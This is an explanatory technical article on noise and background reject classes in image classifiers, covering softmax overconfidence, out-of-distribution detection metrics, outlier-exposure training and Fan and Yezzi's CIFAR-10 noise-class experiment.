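# Noise and background classes in image classifiers: detecting unfamiliar inputs and reshaping decision boundaries

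## Why does an image classifier give every picture one of its labels?

An image classifier assigns each picture one label from a fixed list. An ordinary classifier with K labels, called its known classes, returns one of them for any picture, so a network with ten labels for animals and vehicles will give a chest X-ray one of those ten labels. Engineers add an extra class, number K+1, for pictures that show none of the known classes. It is called a noise class if its training examples are images of random pixels, or a background class if they are real photographs of other things. "Background" here does not refer to the scenery behind an object.

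### From pixels to a label

A digital picture is a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a standard research collection of small photographs in ten classes such as bird, frog and truck, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers describe each one. If each number is a coordinate, the picture is a single point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Fan and Yezzi (2018), in *Towards an Understanding of Neural Networks in Natural-Image Spaces*, describe this space as a grid, since each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, and note that natural pictures are sparse in it. A random grid point almost never looks like a photograph. For CIFAR-10 the grid has 256^3072 points, a number with 7,399 digits, and the training set contains 50,000 of them.

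A neural network turns such a point into K raw scores called logits, one for each known class. The softmax function then converts the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a three-class network produces these logits for some picture:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.71 |
| dog | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.26 |
| ship | −1.0 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

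(The probabilities add up to slightly more than one because they are rounded.) The output is "cat", and researchers usually call the largest probability, here 0.71, the network's confidence.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of −10, −11 and −13 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and −1, because each is lower by 12. A picture that scores badly on every class can therefore get the same label, with the same confidence, as a picture that scores well. The K class probabilities always sum to one, so the classifier cannot assign any probability to "none of these".

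A class's decision region is the set of inputs for which that class has the largest logit. Every input has a largest logit, or a tie for it, so the regions and the surfaces between them fill the input space. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, define the boundary between classes i and j as the set of points where their two logits are equal. This boundary separates the two labels where both logits are larger than all the others.

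In a small demonstration of the forced choice, Fan and Yezzi fed AlexNet, an early deep network with 1,000 labels, hybrid images that combined the fine detail of one photograph with the coarse shapes of another. The network's label matched neither photograph. The researchers attribute this to the network having no category for exceptions.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, which is the average penalty over the training images. The penalty for each image is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Pictures outside the training set don't affect the loss, so training constrains the labels only at the training images and, because networks vary fairly smoothly, in some neighbourhood of them. The fitted formula still produces a label for any other picture, but training hasn't constrained which one.

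In *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?*, Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues plotted decision regions on planes through the input space, each passing through three CIFAR-10 images. The regions were intricate and stayed much the same when they retrained the network from a new random start. When they first shuffled the pixels of the three images, the regions were smooth and nearly featureless. They also proved that a network output that varies slowly enough must take almost the same value on nearly all random-pixel images, with exceptions becoming exponentially rarer as the number of pixels grows.

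*What do CNN neurons learn* (2020) found that a ten-class CIFAR-10 network labelled nearly all random-noise images "bird", even after retraining from different starting weights. Other architectures did the same. A two-class network for cats and dogs labelled all the noise "cat". In each case, the region for that class happened to cover the part of the space where noise images lie, although nobody had trained the network to label noise that way.

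From a given image, a region can extend very far in some directions and end almost immediately in dozens of others. Paiton and colleagues started from CIFAR-10 test images and searched for the nearest boundary in successive directions, each perpendicular to the earlier ones. In an ordinarily trained network, the changes needed to cross the boundary were invisible to the eye for about the first fifty directions.

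### Measuring how well a system spots unfamiliar images

An image is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the known-class training images, and out-of-distribution otherwise. Out-of-distribution images are called near if they resemble the known classes and far if they plainly do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used set of tests, treats photographs of other everyday objects as near to CIFAR-10, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery as far from it.

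With ImageNet, an image collection that usually has 1,000 classes, subject matter no longer cleanly separates near test sets from far ones, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The division between near and far is partly a convention. They count iNaturalist, a set of wildlife photographs, as far from ImageNet, while *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, lists it as near.

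A detector gives each image a familiarity score and accepts the image if the score is above a threshold. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which requires no retraining or extra data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed this score as a baseline for later methods.

Two measures recur in the literature. AUROC is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one: 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. For FPR95, one sets the threshold so that 95% of familiar images pass and then counts the share of unfamiliar images that pass too. If 950 of 1,000 familiar images clear the bar and so do 347 of 1,000 unfamiliar ones, FPR95 is 34.7%. Lower is better. (Some papers, *OpenOOD v1.5* among them, call the unfamiliar images "positive", which reverses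 what a false positive is. AUROC comes out the same either way.)

*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) measured the largest-probability baseline on DenseNet, a network design. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and the Tiny ImageNet images are small crops from photographs.

| Known classes | Unfamiliar images | AUROC | FPR95 |
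|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 95.3% | 34.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97.5% | 12.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 83.0% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 81.8% | 95.4% |

Even with an AUROC of 95%, the detector accepts a third of the unfamiliar photographs. The result in the last row is worse, because a threshold that keeps 95% of the real CIFAR-100 images also keeps 95% of the images of pure static.

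### Why low confidence is an unreliable warning

Classifiers give high probabilities partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of 5 between two classes already means a probability above 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. The AUROC for separating real digits from the noise was still 90%, because the digits usually scored even higher. The probability is a poor estimate of the chance of being right, but it is still useful for ranking inputs.

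A second difficulty is that low confidence reflects ambiguity, not unfamiliarity. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) uses the example of a scrawl halfway between a 1 and a 7. Training on overlapping digits trains the network to split its probability between the two labels for such a scrawl. A photograph of a shirt should also get low confidence, but no training example trains the network to lower its confidence there. At the 95% setting, the baseline flags the shirt only if it lies closer to a decision boundary than about 95% of the familiar images do.

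Classifiers are often less confident on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones. Pearce and colleagues point out that the baseline of using confidence to detect unfamiliar images reaches AUROCs of 75% to 99% across datasets and architectures. They attribute this to the later layers of a deep network, which respond to features that distinguish the known classes. Images without those features produce weaker or unusual responses, and weaker responses spread the probabilities more evenly across the labels.

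They also estimated how much two causes contribute to the baseline's errors. Across five small datasets, a ResNet-18 (another common network design) fell an average of 11.6 points short of a perfect AUROC, using a close relative of the largest-probability score. They attributed 4.2 of those points mainly to unfamiliar images that fall beyond the training data, in regions where the network is highly confident. They attributed the other 7.4 to overlap, where a familiar and an unfamiliar image produce the same final-layer features. The split depends on how well they modelled the density of those features, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. If it is roughly right, adding an extra output without changing the features would do little about the overlap, which is the larger part of the problem. To reduce it, training on the extra class would have to change the features.

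The baseline also performs poorly at larger scale. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports an average FPR95 of 51% for a ResNet-50 trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested on far out-of-distribution images, which are supposed to be easier to detect.

### Confidence far from the training data

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the problem becomes extreme for inputs far from the training data in a very common family of networks. These networks use ReLUs, units that pass positive numbers through unchanged and replace negative ones with zero.

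1. Fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, and every remaining operation is linear up to a constant. The whole network reduces to f(x) = Vx + a, with one row of the matrix V and one entry of a for each class.
2. There are finitely many on-off patterns. They cut the input space into finitely many convex, flat-sided pieces, each with its own V and a.
3. Take an input x and scale it by a growing factor α. The points αx form a straight ray, and a straight line cannot leave a convex piece and come back to it. With finitely many pieces available, the ray must eventually stay in one for good.
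4. Inside that last piece the logit of class k is α⟨vₖ, x⟩ + aₖ, a straight line in α with slope ⟨vₖ, x⟩. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead of the others without limit, and softmax sends its probability to 1.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the logits of three classes have slopes 0.3, 0.2 and −0.1 along the ray and constants 0, 1 and 0. At α = 1, the second class leads with a probability of 0.60. At α = 10, the first two classes tie at just under 0.50 each, and the ray crosses the boundary between them. At α = 100, the logits are 30, 21 and −10, and the first class has a probability of 0.9999. Confidence dips at the boundary and then rises towards 1, even though the input is now 100 times as far out as at α = 1.

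The theorem requires that no piece has two identical rows in V, and it holds for every direction except those in which two classes tie for the steepest slope. Hein and colleagues regard the condition as very mild, since ordinary training gives no reason for two rows to be identical. Dividing all logits by a constant does not help, because the gaps between them still grow without limit. Far from all data, a classifier should ideally give each class a probability of 1/K, and Hein and colleagues show that an older design, the radial basis function network, approaches this.

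The result does not apply to every modern network. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) notes that layer normalization, a rescaling step common in transformer networks, keeps the logits bounded, so the probability cannot get arbitrarily close to 1. Batch normalization, common in convolutional networks, does not bound the logits. Even bounded logits can be far enough apart to give a confidence of 99.9%.

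The theorem does not directly apply to real images, as Hein and colleagues acknowledge, because rescaled pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a picture cannot be scaled up indefinitely without leaving that range. They tested whether high confidence persists within the range by multiplying images of uniform noise by the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence, with a median of 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network, and then projecting the results back into it. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset, still got a confidence above 95%.

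Magnifying the noise by a factor of 8.1 pushes nearly nine in ten of its values past the maximum, so most of the picture is saturated. Pearce and colleagues object that magnification is the obvious way to make an outlier in two dimensions but has little to do with the unfamiliar photographs that a classifier actually meets. The objection is fair for the theorem, but Hein and colleagues also tested unfamiliar images without magnification. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images, 80% on photographs of house numbers and 83% on smoothed noise. FPR95 was 78% for the house numbers and 82% for the noise.

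### The proposed remedy

With an extra class, the classifier must still give every picture a label, and its decision regions still fill the whole space, but one of them, the reject region, now means "none of the known classes". Engineers train this class on outliers, which are noise or unrelated pictures that stand in for everything else. Advocates make two separate claims for the extra class, that it helps detect unfamiliar inputs and that it reshapes the decision boundaries.

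Fan and Yezzi argue that noise examples mark out parts of the space where no natural image belongs, and that this pushes the decision boundaries towards the centre of each known category. If so, the extra noise class might help the classifier classify ordinary pictures, even if it is never given an unfamiliar one.

A reject class might also help detect unfamiliar inputs. In *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) contrast the open-ended regions of an ordinary classifier with the closed ones that a reject class could produce. They hope the reject class will have the steepest slope in every piece that stretches to infinity, so that the classifier confidently rejects far-away inputs, but they say they cannot guarantee this.

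An extra class could provide one of these benefits without the other. The classifier might assign every noise image to it without any change in the boundary between cats and dogs. Or adding the class might shift that boundary and improve accuracy a little, while the classifier still labels foxes as dogs.

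## How is a noise or background class added, and what does it learn?

An engineer can add an extra class by changing only the network's last layer and its training set. *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift* (Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues, 2021) uses a very simple version of this method.

### The recipe

1. Widen the last layer from K outputs to K+1. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features in the layer before it, plus a constant, so with 128 features the new output adds only 129 numbers to the network.
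2. Collect outliers and give all of them the label K+1, whatever they show.
3. Train on the known-class images and the outliers together, with the softmax now running over K+1 logits.
4. In use, reject a picture if the extra class has the largest output, or if its probability is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise return the best known class.

The loss is the usual one, known as cross-entropy, with a weight λ on the outliers:

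L = average over known-class images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−log p_{K+1}(x)]

The new output makes the overall level of the logits matter, which an ordinary softmax ignores. With the earlier logits of 2, 1 and −1 for cat, dog and ship, an extra class with a logit of 0 gets a probability of 0.09. If those three logits all drop by 12, to −10, −11 and −13, the extra class gets 0.9999. A picture that scores badly on every known class can therefore be assigned to the extra class.

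Suppose an outlier has logits 2, 1, −1 and 0 for cat, dog, ship and the extra class. Its probabilities are 0.64, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.09, and the penalty is −log 0.09, or about 2.4. With cross-entropy, the slope of the penalty with respect to each logit is the probability minus its target, which is 1 for the extra class and 0 for the others. The slope is therefore −0.91 for the extra logit, 0.64 for the cat logit and 0.03 for the ship logit, so a training step pushes the extra logit up and the cat logit down but hardly moves the ship logit. The same step adjusts the earlier layers, so outliers also influence the features that separate cats from dogs.

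Researchers differ in how many outliers they use. Thulasidasan and colleagues added 100,000 small web images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. Averaging the loss over all the images together would amount to λ = 2, although the formula in their paper gives the two sets' averages equal weight. In *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) put 128 known-class images and 256 outliers in each training batch but averaged the loss over each group separately. This keeps λ at 1, so the larger number of outliers only adds variety. Varying λ from 0.1 to 2 made little difference in their CIFAR-10 results, but on CIFAR-100, weights of 0.25 or less gave an average FPR95 of 41% to 42%, compared with 33% for weights of 1 and 2.

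Rejecting an image when the extra class has the largest output needs no tuning, but the result depends on λ, because a heavier weight on the outliers raises the extra class's probability for all images. A threshold can correct for this, and it can be set without unfamiliar images by choosing the value that lets 95% of held-out familiar images pass. Thulasidasan and colleagues use a threshold whose value depends on how much risk the application can tolerate. The test takes no more computation than ordinary classification, since the network produces all K+1 outputs in one pass.

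### From Chow's rule to "rubbish"

Classifiers had the option of refusing to answer long before this kind of training, and at first it involved no outliers. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the option to work by C.-K. Chow in 1957. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) described the best rejection rule and showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejection rate. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* explains that, under this rule, a classifier should abstain when the expected loss from answering exceeds the loss from rejecting. If a mistake has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0.2, the classifier should abstain when its largest class probability is below 0.8. It should therefore abstain at 0.71, where the expected loss from answering is 0.29, and answer at 0.85.

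Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline is Chow's rule with softmax outputs in place of the true probabilities. Chow's rule is the best possible if every input belongs to a known class and the only doubt is which one. In *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021) call this ambiguity rejection and distinguish it from novelty rejection, where the input is unlike anything in the training data. They also sort rejectors by how closely each is tied to the classifier. Chow's rule works on a finished classifier's output, whereas an extra class is part of the classifier, so the two influence each other during training. Hendrickx and colleagues count that as an advantage, but an extra class can also change how the network treats familiar pictures.

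In the late 1980s, *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits*, by Denker, Gardner and colleagues, described a network that read digits from US mail and rejected a small percentage as unclassifiable. Researchers also began to train networks on junk inputs. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, calls this negative training and credits Linden and Kindermann with the idea. Bromley and Denker (1993) applied it to digits in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*.

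Vasconcelos describes two ways to train a network to reject random patterns. One is to add a "rejection" output and train the network to assign random patterns to it. The other is to train all the existing outputs to stay low on random patterns, which was possible because each output in those networks could vary independently between 0 and 1. Softmax outputs cannot all be low, so the nearest equivalent today is to train them to be equal.

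To see what a digit network had learned, Vasconcelos froze its weights, fed it random pixels and adjusted them until the network classified the pattern as a digit with high confidence. The resulting patterns hardly looked like digits. With negative training, they looked somewhat better but were still indistinct. Vasconcelos objected that nothing guarantees the network will reject a pattern that differs from both the digits and the random examples used in negative training. The same objection applies to a noise class in a modern network.

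### What an ideal network would estimate

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what the extra class converges to in an ideal network, one that can fit any function and is trained to the lowest possible loss on unlimited data.

Suppose a ten-class network with an extra class for outliers is trained on 100 practically identical images. Seventy come from the known-class data, including 42 labeled "cat", and the other 30 are outliers. The network has to give all 100 the same probabilities, and cross-entropy is lowest when those probabilities match the frequencies. The ideal output is therefore 0.42 for cat and 0.30 for the extra class. The 0.42 equals 0.7, the share of images from the known-class data, times 0.6, the share of those labeled "cat".

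In general, for any picture x:

- for each known class y, p(y|x) = p(y|x, in) · p(in|x)
- for the extra class, p(K+1|x) = 1 − p(in|x)
- p(in|x) = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ · p(x|out))

Here p(x|in) is the density of the known-class data at x, or how closely such images are packed around that point, and p(x|out) is the same for the outliers. The network thus estimates an ordinary classifier, p(y|x, in), and a detector, p(in|x), and multiplies them.

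"Out" in these formulas refers only to the outliers used in training. Even if the unfamiliar pictures the classifier meets in use come from elsewhere, the ideal detector's output still depends on whether a picture is more like the known-class data or the training outliers. Where both densities are zero, p(in|x) is undefined, and a real network extrapolates. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore think it reasonable to choose outliers that cover the whole input space, as uniform noise does. They also warn that their results describe the limit of perfect training, which real networks may approach extremely slowly.

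In the factorisation, the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" both contain p(in|x), so it cancels in their ratio. In the ideal case, an extra class therefore takes over some inputs previously assigned to either class but does not move the boundary between them. Any shift in that boundary must come from departures from the ideal in real training, such as limited data or features used both to separate the classes and to detect unfamiliar inputs.

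The formula also shows that changing λ can change the label, even when the picture and the data stay the same. In the counting example, the two densities are in the ratio 7 to 3. With λ = 1, the label is "cat", which has probability 0.42 against 0.30 for the extra class. With λ = 2, p(in|x) falls to 7/13, or 0.54, and the label becomes the extra class, with probability 0.46 against 0.32 for "cat".

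### Three familiarity scores

Bitterwolf and colleagues compare three ways to turn the K+1 outputs into a familiarity score. We write m for the largest known-class probability p(y|x, in), which is the classifier's confidence if the picture is assumed to be in-distribution.

- s1 = p(in|x), which is one minus the extra class's probability
- s2 = s1 · m, which is the largest known-class output
- s3 = s1 · (m − 1/K) + 1/K, which is s2 plus a K-th part of the extra class's probability

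The scores can rank the same pictures differently. In this made-up example with K = 10, picture A is the one from the counting example.

| Picture | m | s1 | s2 | s3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

From most to least familiar, the pictures rank A, B, C by s1; B, A, C by s2; and B, C, A by s3. If the network instead rejects a picture when the extra class has the largest output, it accepts A and rejects B and C. The extra class has the largest output whenever s1 is below 1/(1 + m), so a picture that is ambiguous to the classifier needs a higher s1 to be accepted than one with an obvious label.

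If the unfamiliar pictures at deployment come from the same source as the training outliers, s1 is the best possible score. Thulasidasan and colleagues threshold the extra class's probability, which is equivalent to using s1. When the sources differ, s1 may be a poor guide, and the classifier's own confidence can partly compensate. A picture gets a high s2 only if it looks in-distribution and clearly belongs to one class.

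The third score, s3, can fail to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones, which Bitterwolf and colleagues illustrate with one-euro coins. In their example, a classifier sorts photographs of the coins by issuing country, and poker chips are the outliers. One side of the coin is the same in every country, so an ideal classifier shown that side gives each of ten countries a probability of 0.1. Because the picture is clearly of a coin, s1 is 1 and s2 is 0.1, while both are 0 for a poker chip. But s3 is 0.1 for both pictures, so it cannot separate them. Since s1 can also be unreliable when the sources differ, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend s2 as the safest choice when little is known about the unfamiliar pictures. On average, the three scores performed about equally well in their tests.

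### Training on outliers without an extra class

The best-known alternative keeps the K outputs and trains the network to be undecided about outliers. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, use this loss:

L = average over known-class images of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x)]

The second term is smallest when all K probabilities equal 1/K. For images, they set λ to 0.5, chosen to keep classification accuracy nearly unchanged. In most of their image experiments, they fine-tuned an already trained classifier for ten epochs (passes through the training data). The familiarity score is the largest probability, as in the baseline.

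The counting example shows what this uniform-target training converges to. Of the 100 practically identical images, 42 are again cats and 30 are outliers. Each outlier now counts as a tenth of an example of every class, so the 30 outliers add 3 to each class. "Cat" ends up with 45 out of 100, so the largest probability is 0.45, which is s3. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that this holds in general, so an ideal network trained this way has the blind spot for the common side of the coin.

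With finite training, the methods may give different results. Hendrycks and colleagues report that reject classes performed less well in their experiments, while Thulasidasan and colleagues report the opposite.

Energy training also keeps K outputs, but it uses the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. The energy of a picture is E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ). It is −2.35 for the logits 2, 1 and −1, and 9.65 when each logit is lower by 12. The loss penalises known-class images whose energy is above a limit m_in and outliers whose energy is below a higher limit m_out. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that the ideal energy is the average of the two limits, weighted by the chance that the picture is in-distribution:

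E = p(in|x) · m_in + (1 − p(in|x)) · m_out

With limits of −10 and −2, a picture with p(in|x) = 0.7 gets an energy of −7.6. The energy falls steadily as p(in|x) rises, so ranking pictures by low energy is the same as ranking them by s1.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs by their energy is close to using an extra class. The extra class's probability is 1/(1 + exp(−E − z)), where E is the energy and z is the extra logit. If z were fixed at 0, the probability would depend only on the energy. In a trained network, z varies from picture to picture, which gives the detector some additional freedom.

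A third design has K+1 outputs but keeps the last one out of the softmax. The first K form an ordinary classifier, trained only on known-class images. The last is a yes-or-no output trained to distinguish those images from outliers, and ideally it equals p(in|x), or s1. The two parts interact only through the features they share. Because the yes-or-no output needs no class labels, it can also be trained on unlabelled in-distribution images, which an extra class cannot use directly.

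### Why noise turns the detector into a density estimate

If the outliers are uniform noise, with every pixel value equally likely, the ideal detector takes a special form. Rescale the pixel values to lie between 0 and 1, and the noise has a density of exactly 1 at every point. The formula for s1 becomes

s1 = p(x|in) / (p(x|in) + λ)

This expression always rises with p(x|in). With λ = 1, densities of 0.5, 5 and 50 give scores of 0.33, 0.83 and 0.98. With λ = 2, they give 0.20, 0.71 and 0.96, in the same order. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the order of the scores, so an ideal classifier trained to tell the known classes from uniform noise detects unfamiliar pictures exactly as well as using the density of the training data as the score.

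Density turns out to be a weak guide. Hendrycks and colleagues tested PixelCNN++, a model that estimates the density of images, after training it on CIFAR-10. It generally gave photographs of house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10's own test images. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared such a model with a classifier they trained to tell CIFAR-10 from uniform noise, and measured the AUROC on several kinds of unfamiliar images:

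| Unfamiliar images | PixelCNN++ density | Classifier trained against noise |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 100% | 100% |
| House numbers | 7% | 71% |
| Classrooms | 89% | 35% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53% | 47% |

Figures below 50% mean that the detector mostly scored the unfamiliar images as more familiar than the real ones. Both methods separate noise perfectly but are unreliable on photographs. In theory they should rank images identically, but their rankings differ, so at least one of them is far from the ideal. Bitterwolf and colleagues attribute the differences to chance, because random noise almost never resembles a photograph and so doesn't constrain how either method scores photographs.

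A rough calculation shows how little the classifier has to learn. A colour value takes 8 bits to store, and noise cannot be compressed below that. Suppose a density model could encode CIFAR-10 pictures in 3 bits per value and some unfamiliar photograph in 4. Over an image's 3,072 values, the model would give the familiar pictures 2^15,360 times the density of noise, and the unfamiliar photograph 2^12,288 times. Both would get an s1 that differs from 1 by less than one part in 10^3,000. An ideal network would still rank them correctly, but learning to do so would barely reduce a real network's loss, which is practically zero either way. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiment, the loss fell almost to zero within the first few epochs.

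Their classifier had a single yes-or-no task and no class labels. A full noise-class network also learns to tell cats from dogs, and s2 uses that, so the network could do better than the results in the last column of the table. But the improvement would have to come from the classifier or the shared features, because the noise itself teaches the extra output to recognise noise. With real photographs as outliers, the detector has to learn how the known classes differ from other photographs, which is much closer to the task it will face in use.

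### Several reject outputs

All the outliers go into one extra class, however little they have in common. Thulasidasan and colleagues acknowledge a theoretical worry that this class might catch only outliers whose features line up with its own weights. The worry can be made exact, because the points in final-layer feature space where a single extra class has the highest logit form a convex set, which contains the straight line between any two of its points. The points where the extra class's probability exceeds a threshold also form a convex set. Suppose there is one feature, with the known classes near 0 and outliers near −5 and 5. A single extra logit cannot be the highest at both ends without also being the highest in the middle. Two extra logits, one rising to the left and one to the right, can cover both ends and leave the middle to the known classes. A deep network can also avoid the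 problem with one extra class, because its earlier layers can learn to move both groups of outliers to the same side. Thulasidasan and colleagues respond to the worry only by saying that one class worked well in their experiments.

Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Learning for Generalizable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use several reject outputs, five for datasets with ten classes and ten for CIFAR-100. They first train the classifier on the known classes alone, then continue with a weight λ of 5 and mixed batches containing five times as many outliers as known-class images. The outliers aren't sorted into groups, so their labels come from the network's own outputs. If an outlier's largest output is a reject output, that output becomes its target for this step. If the largest output is a known class, the outlier gets a random reject label. To judge a new picture,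 they add up the probabilities of all the reject outputs.

An ideal network would gain nothing from having several reject outputs instead of one. Their probabilities would add up to 1 − p(in|x), the same as for a single extra class, however the outliers were divided among them. Any benefit has to come from making the task easier for a real network to learn.

There is little evidence that using several reject outputs helps. Mohseni and colleagues tried between 1 and 50 reject outputs on CIFAR-10 and got an average AUROC of 91.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, with 1 to 100 reject outputs, the average was 79.2% and the standard deviation 5.4 points. They call the effect of the number of outputs mild, which fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100. They also argue that several outputs allow better scores than a single one, but the alternatives they tested, such as taking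 the largest reject probability instead of the sum, differed by less than one point.

Real labels for the outliers may help more than labels the network generates. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a system for recognising skin diseases whose designers knew which disease each outlier showed. Training with a separate class for each outlier disease and adding up those classes' probabilities detected unseen diseases much better than treating all the outliers as one class.

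## What did the random-noise experiment on CIFAR-10 find?

Fan and Yezzi added a noise class to a small CIFAR-10 classifier, and its accuracy on ordinary test pictures rose from 74.67% to 75.29%. They described the experiment in a 2018 preprint and a 2019 workshop paper. They had hoped that noise would fill the empty space among the known classes and push the decision boundaries towards the centre of each class. The gain is small but probably real, though the experiment provides much less evidence about whether the boundaries moved.

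### Natural pictures as scattered islands

Fan and Yezzi infer that natural pictures form many separate islands, because such pictures are so sparse among all possible ones. Two pictures are on the same island if a series of small changes to the pixel values can turn one into the other, with every picture along the way still looking natural. A photograph and a lightly filtered copy would be on the same island, but photographs of two different cats might not be.

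They cite evidence that a neural network, by contrast, tends to give each class one connected region. In *Modeling Natural-Image Spaces for Single-Label Image Classification & Photo-Realistic Style Transfer*, a dissertation that extends this work, Fan (2020) argues that the network may therefore have to build somewhat arbitrary bridges between islands of the same class, across space that contains no natural pictures. A noise class gives the network another label for that space.

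That natural images form separate islands is a hypothesis, and it doesn't follow from their sparsity alone. A pencil line covers almost none of a page but is still in one piece. If underexposed photographs count as natural, a photograph of a cat and one of a ship are on the same island, because one could gradually dim the cat to black and then brighten the ship from black.

A single boundary between the centres of the cat and dog classes cannot move towards both centres. Fan and Yezzi's claim therefore depends on a gap opening between the classes. Their illustration shows this gap as a strip of noise, so that each class has its own boundary with the noise.

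### The network, the noise and the subsets

Fan and Yezzi adapted their network from example code for MATLAB, MathWorks' commercial programming environment. The example, *Train Object Detector Using R-CNN Deep Learning*, uses a network with three convolutional layers and a hidden layer of 64 units, trained for 40 epochs in batches of 128 images. MathWorks reports an accuracy of 74.56% on CIFAR-10 and says further training would improve it.

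For the main comparison, Fan and Yezzi trained an eleventh output on images of uniform noise. The training set had 50,000 real images, 5,000 per class, and 25,000 noise images, five times as many as in each real class. The test set contained only real images from the ten known classes. They trained each version of the network 50 times on the same data and averaged the results.

They also trained on subsets of the data. To choose these, they used an already trained network to split the training images into those it classified correctly and those it misclassified. They sorted each group by the network's confidence in its predicted label, then kept the most or least confident 25%, 50% or 75%, which gave twelve subsets.

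| Share of training images | Confidence on correct images | Confidence on misclassified images | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | low | low | 27.12% | 30.82% | +3.70 |
| 25% | low | high | 19.26% | 21.32% | +2.06 |
| 25% | high | low | 53.61% | 55.27% | +1.66 |
| 25% | high | high | 51.49% | 53.26% | +1.77 |
| 50% | low | low | 52.16% | 53.11% | +0.95 |
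| 50% | low | high | 41.07% | 40.82% | −0.25 |
| 50% | high | low | 65.78% | 66.37% | +0.59 |
| 50% | high | high | 60.48% | 65.13% | +4.65 |
| 75% | low | low | 68.76% | 70.03% | +1.27 |
| 75% | low | high | 60.55% | 61.95% | +1.40 |
| 75% | high | low | 70.81% | 71.05% | +0.24 |
| 75% | high | high | 70.85% | 71.42% | +0.57 |
| 100% | all | all | 74.67% | 75.29% | +0.62 |

Noise helped in eleven of the twelve subsets, and it generally helped more when there were fewer real images. The average change was 2.3 points for the quarter-sized subsets, 1.5 for the half-sized ones and 0.9 for the largest. The half-sized average includes a single jump of 4.65 points, which Fan and Yezzi don't explain. Without that jump, the average would be 0.4.

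The classifiers labelled hardly any test pictures as noise, the eleventh class. The average number per 10,000 ranged from 5.36 for one of the quarter-sized subsets to 0.14 for one of the largest. The test set contained no noise, so every such label was an error and could only lower accuracy. The gain in accuracy must therefore come from better choices among the ten known classes.

### Which kinds of noise helped

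Fan and Yezzi also varied the noise, mostly using Gaussian noise, whose pixel values cluster around an average. The noise raised accuracy only if the values were spread widely enough, and it worked best when their average was in the middle of the brightness range. Both findings suggest that noise works better when it resembles uniform noise.

More noise images helped up to a point. With 500,000 noise images, 100 times the number of real images in a class, training took much longer and accuracy improved little. Fan and Yezzi conclude that noise contains a limited amount of information about what a natural image is not, and that the network soon exhausts it.

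Fan and Yezzi then smoothed the noise with filters of increasing size, which makes neighbouring pixels more alike. The smoother the noise, the worse the classifier did. They attribute this to smoothed noise looking more natural, which makes it a poorer example of what the classifier should exclude.

Training the extra class on images of a single solid colour lowered accuracy. Three numbers describe such an image, so these images form a three-dimensional set within a space of 3,072 dimensions. Fan and Yezzi argue that such a thin set is hard for a network to separate from the surrounding space. The drop also fits the trend for smoothed noise, since smoothing an image completely makes all its pixels identical.

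Accuracy also fell when the researchers combined Gaussian noise with various averages, spreads and degrees of smoothing in one extra class. They suggest that the mixture forms several separate clusters, which a network has trouble joining into one region. But the smoothed noise alone might have caused some of the drop.

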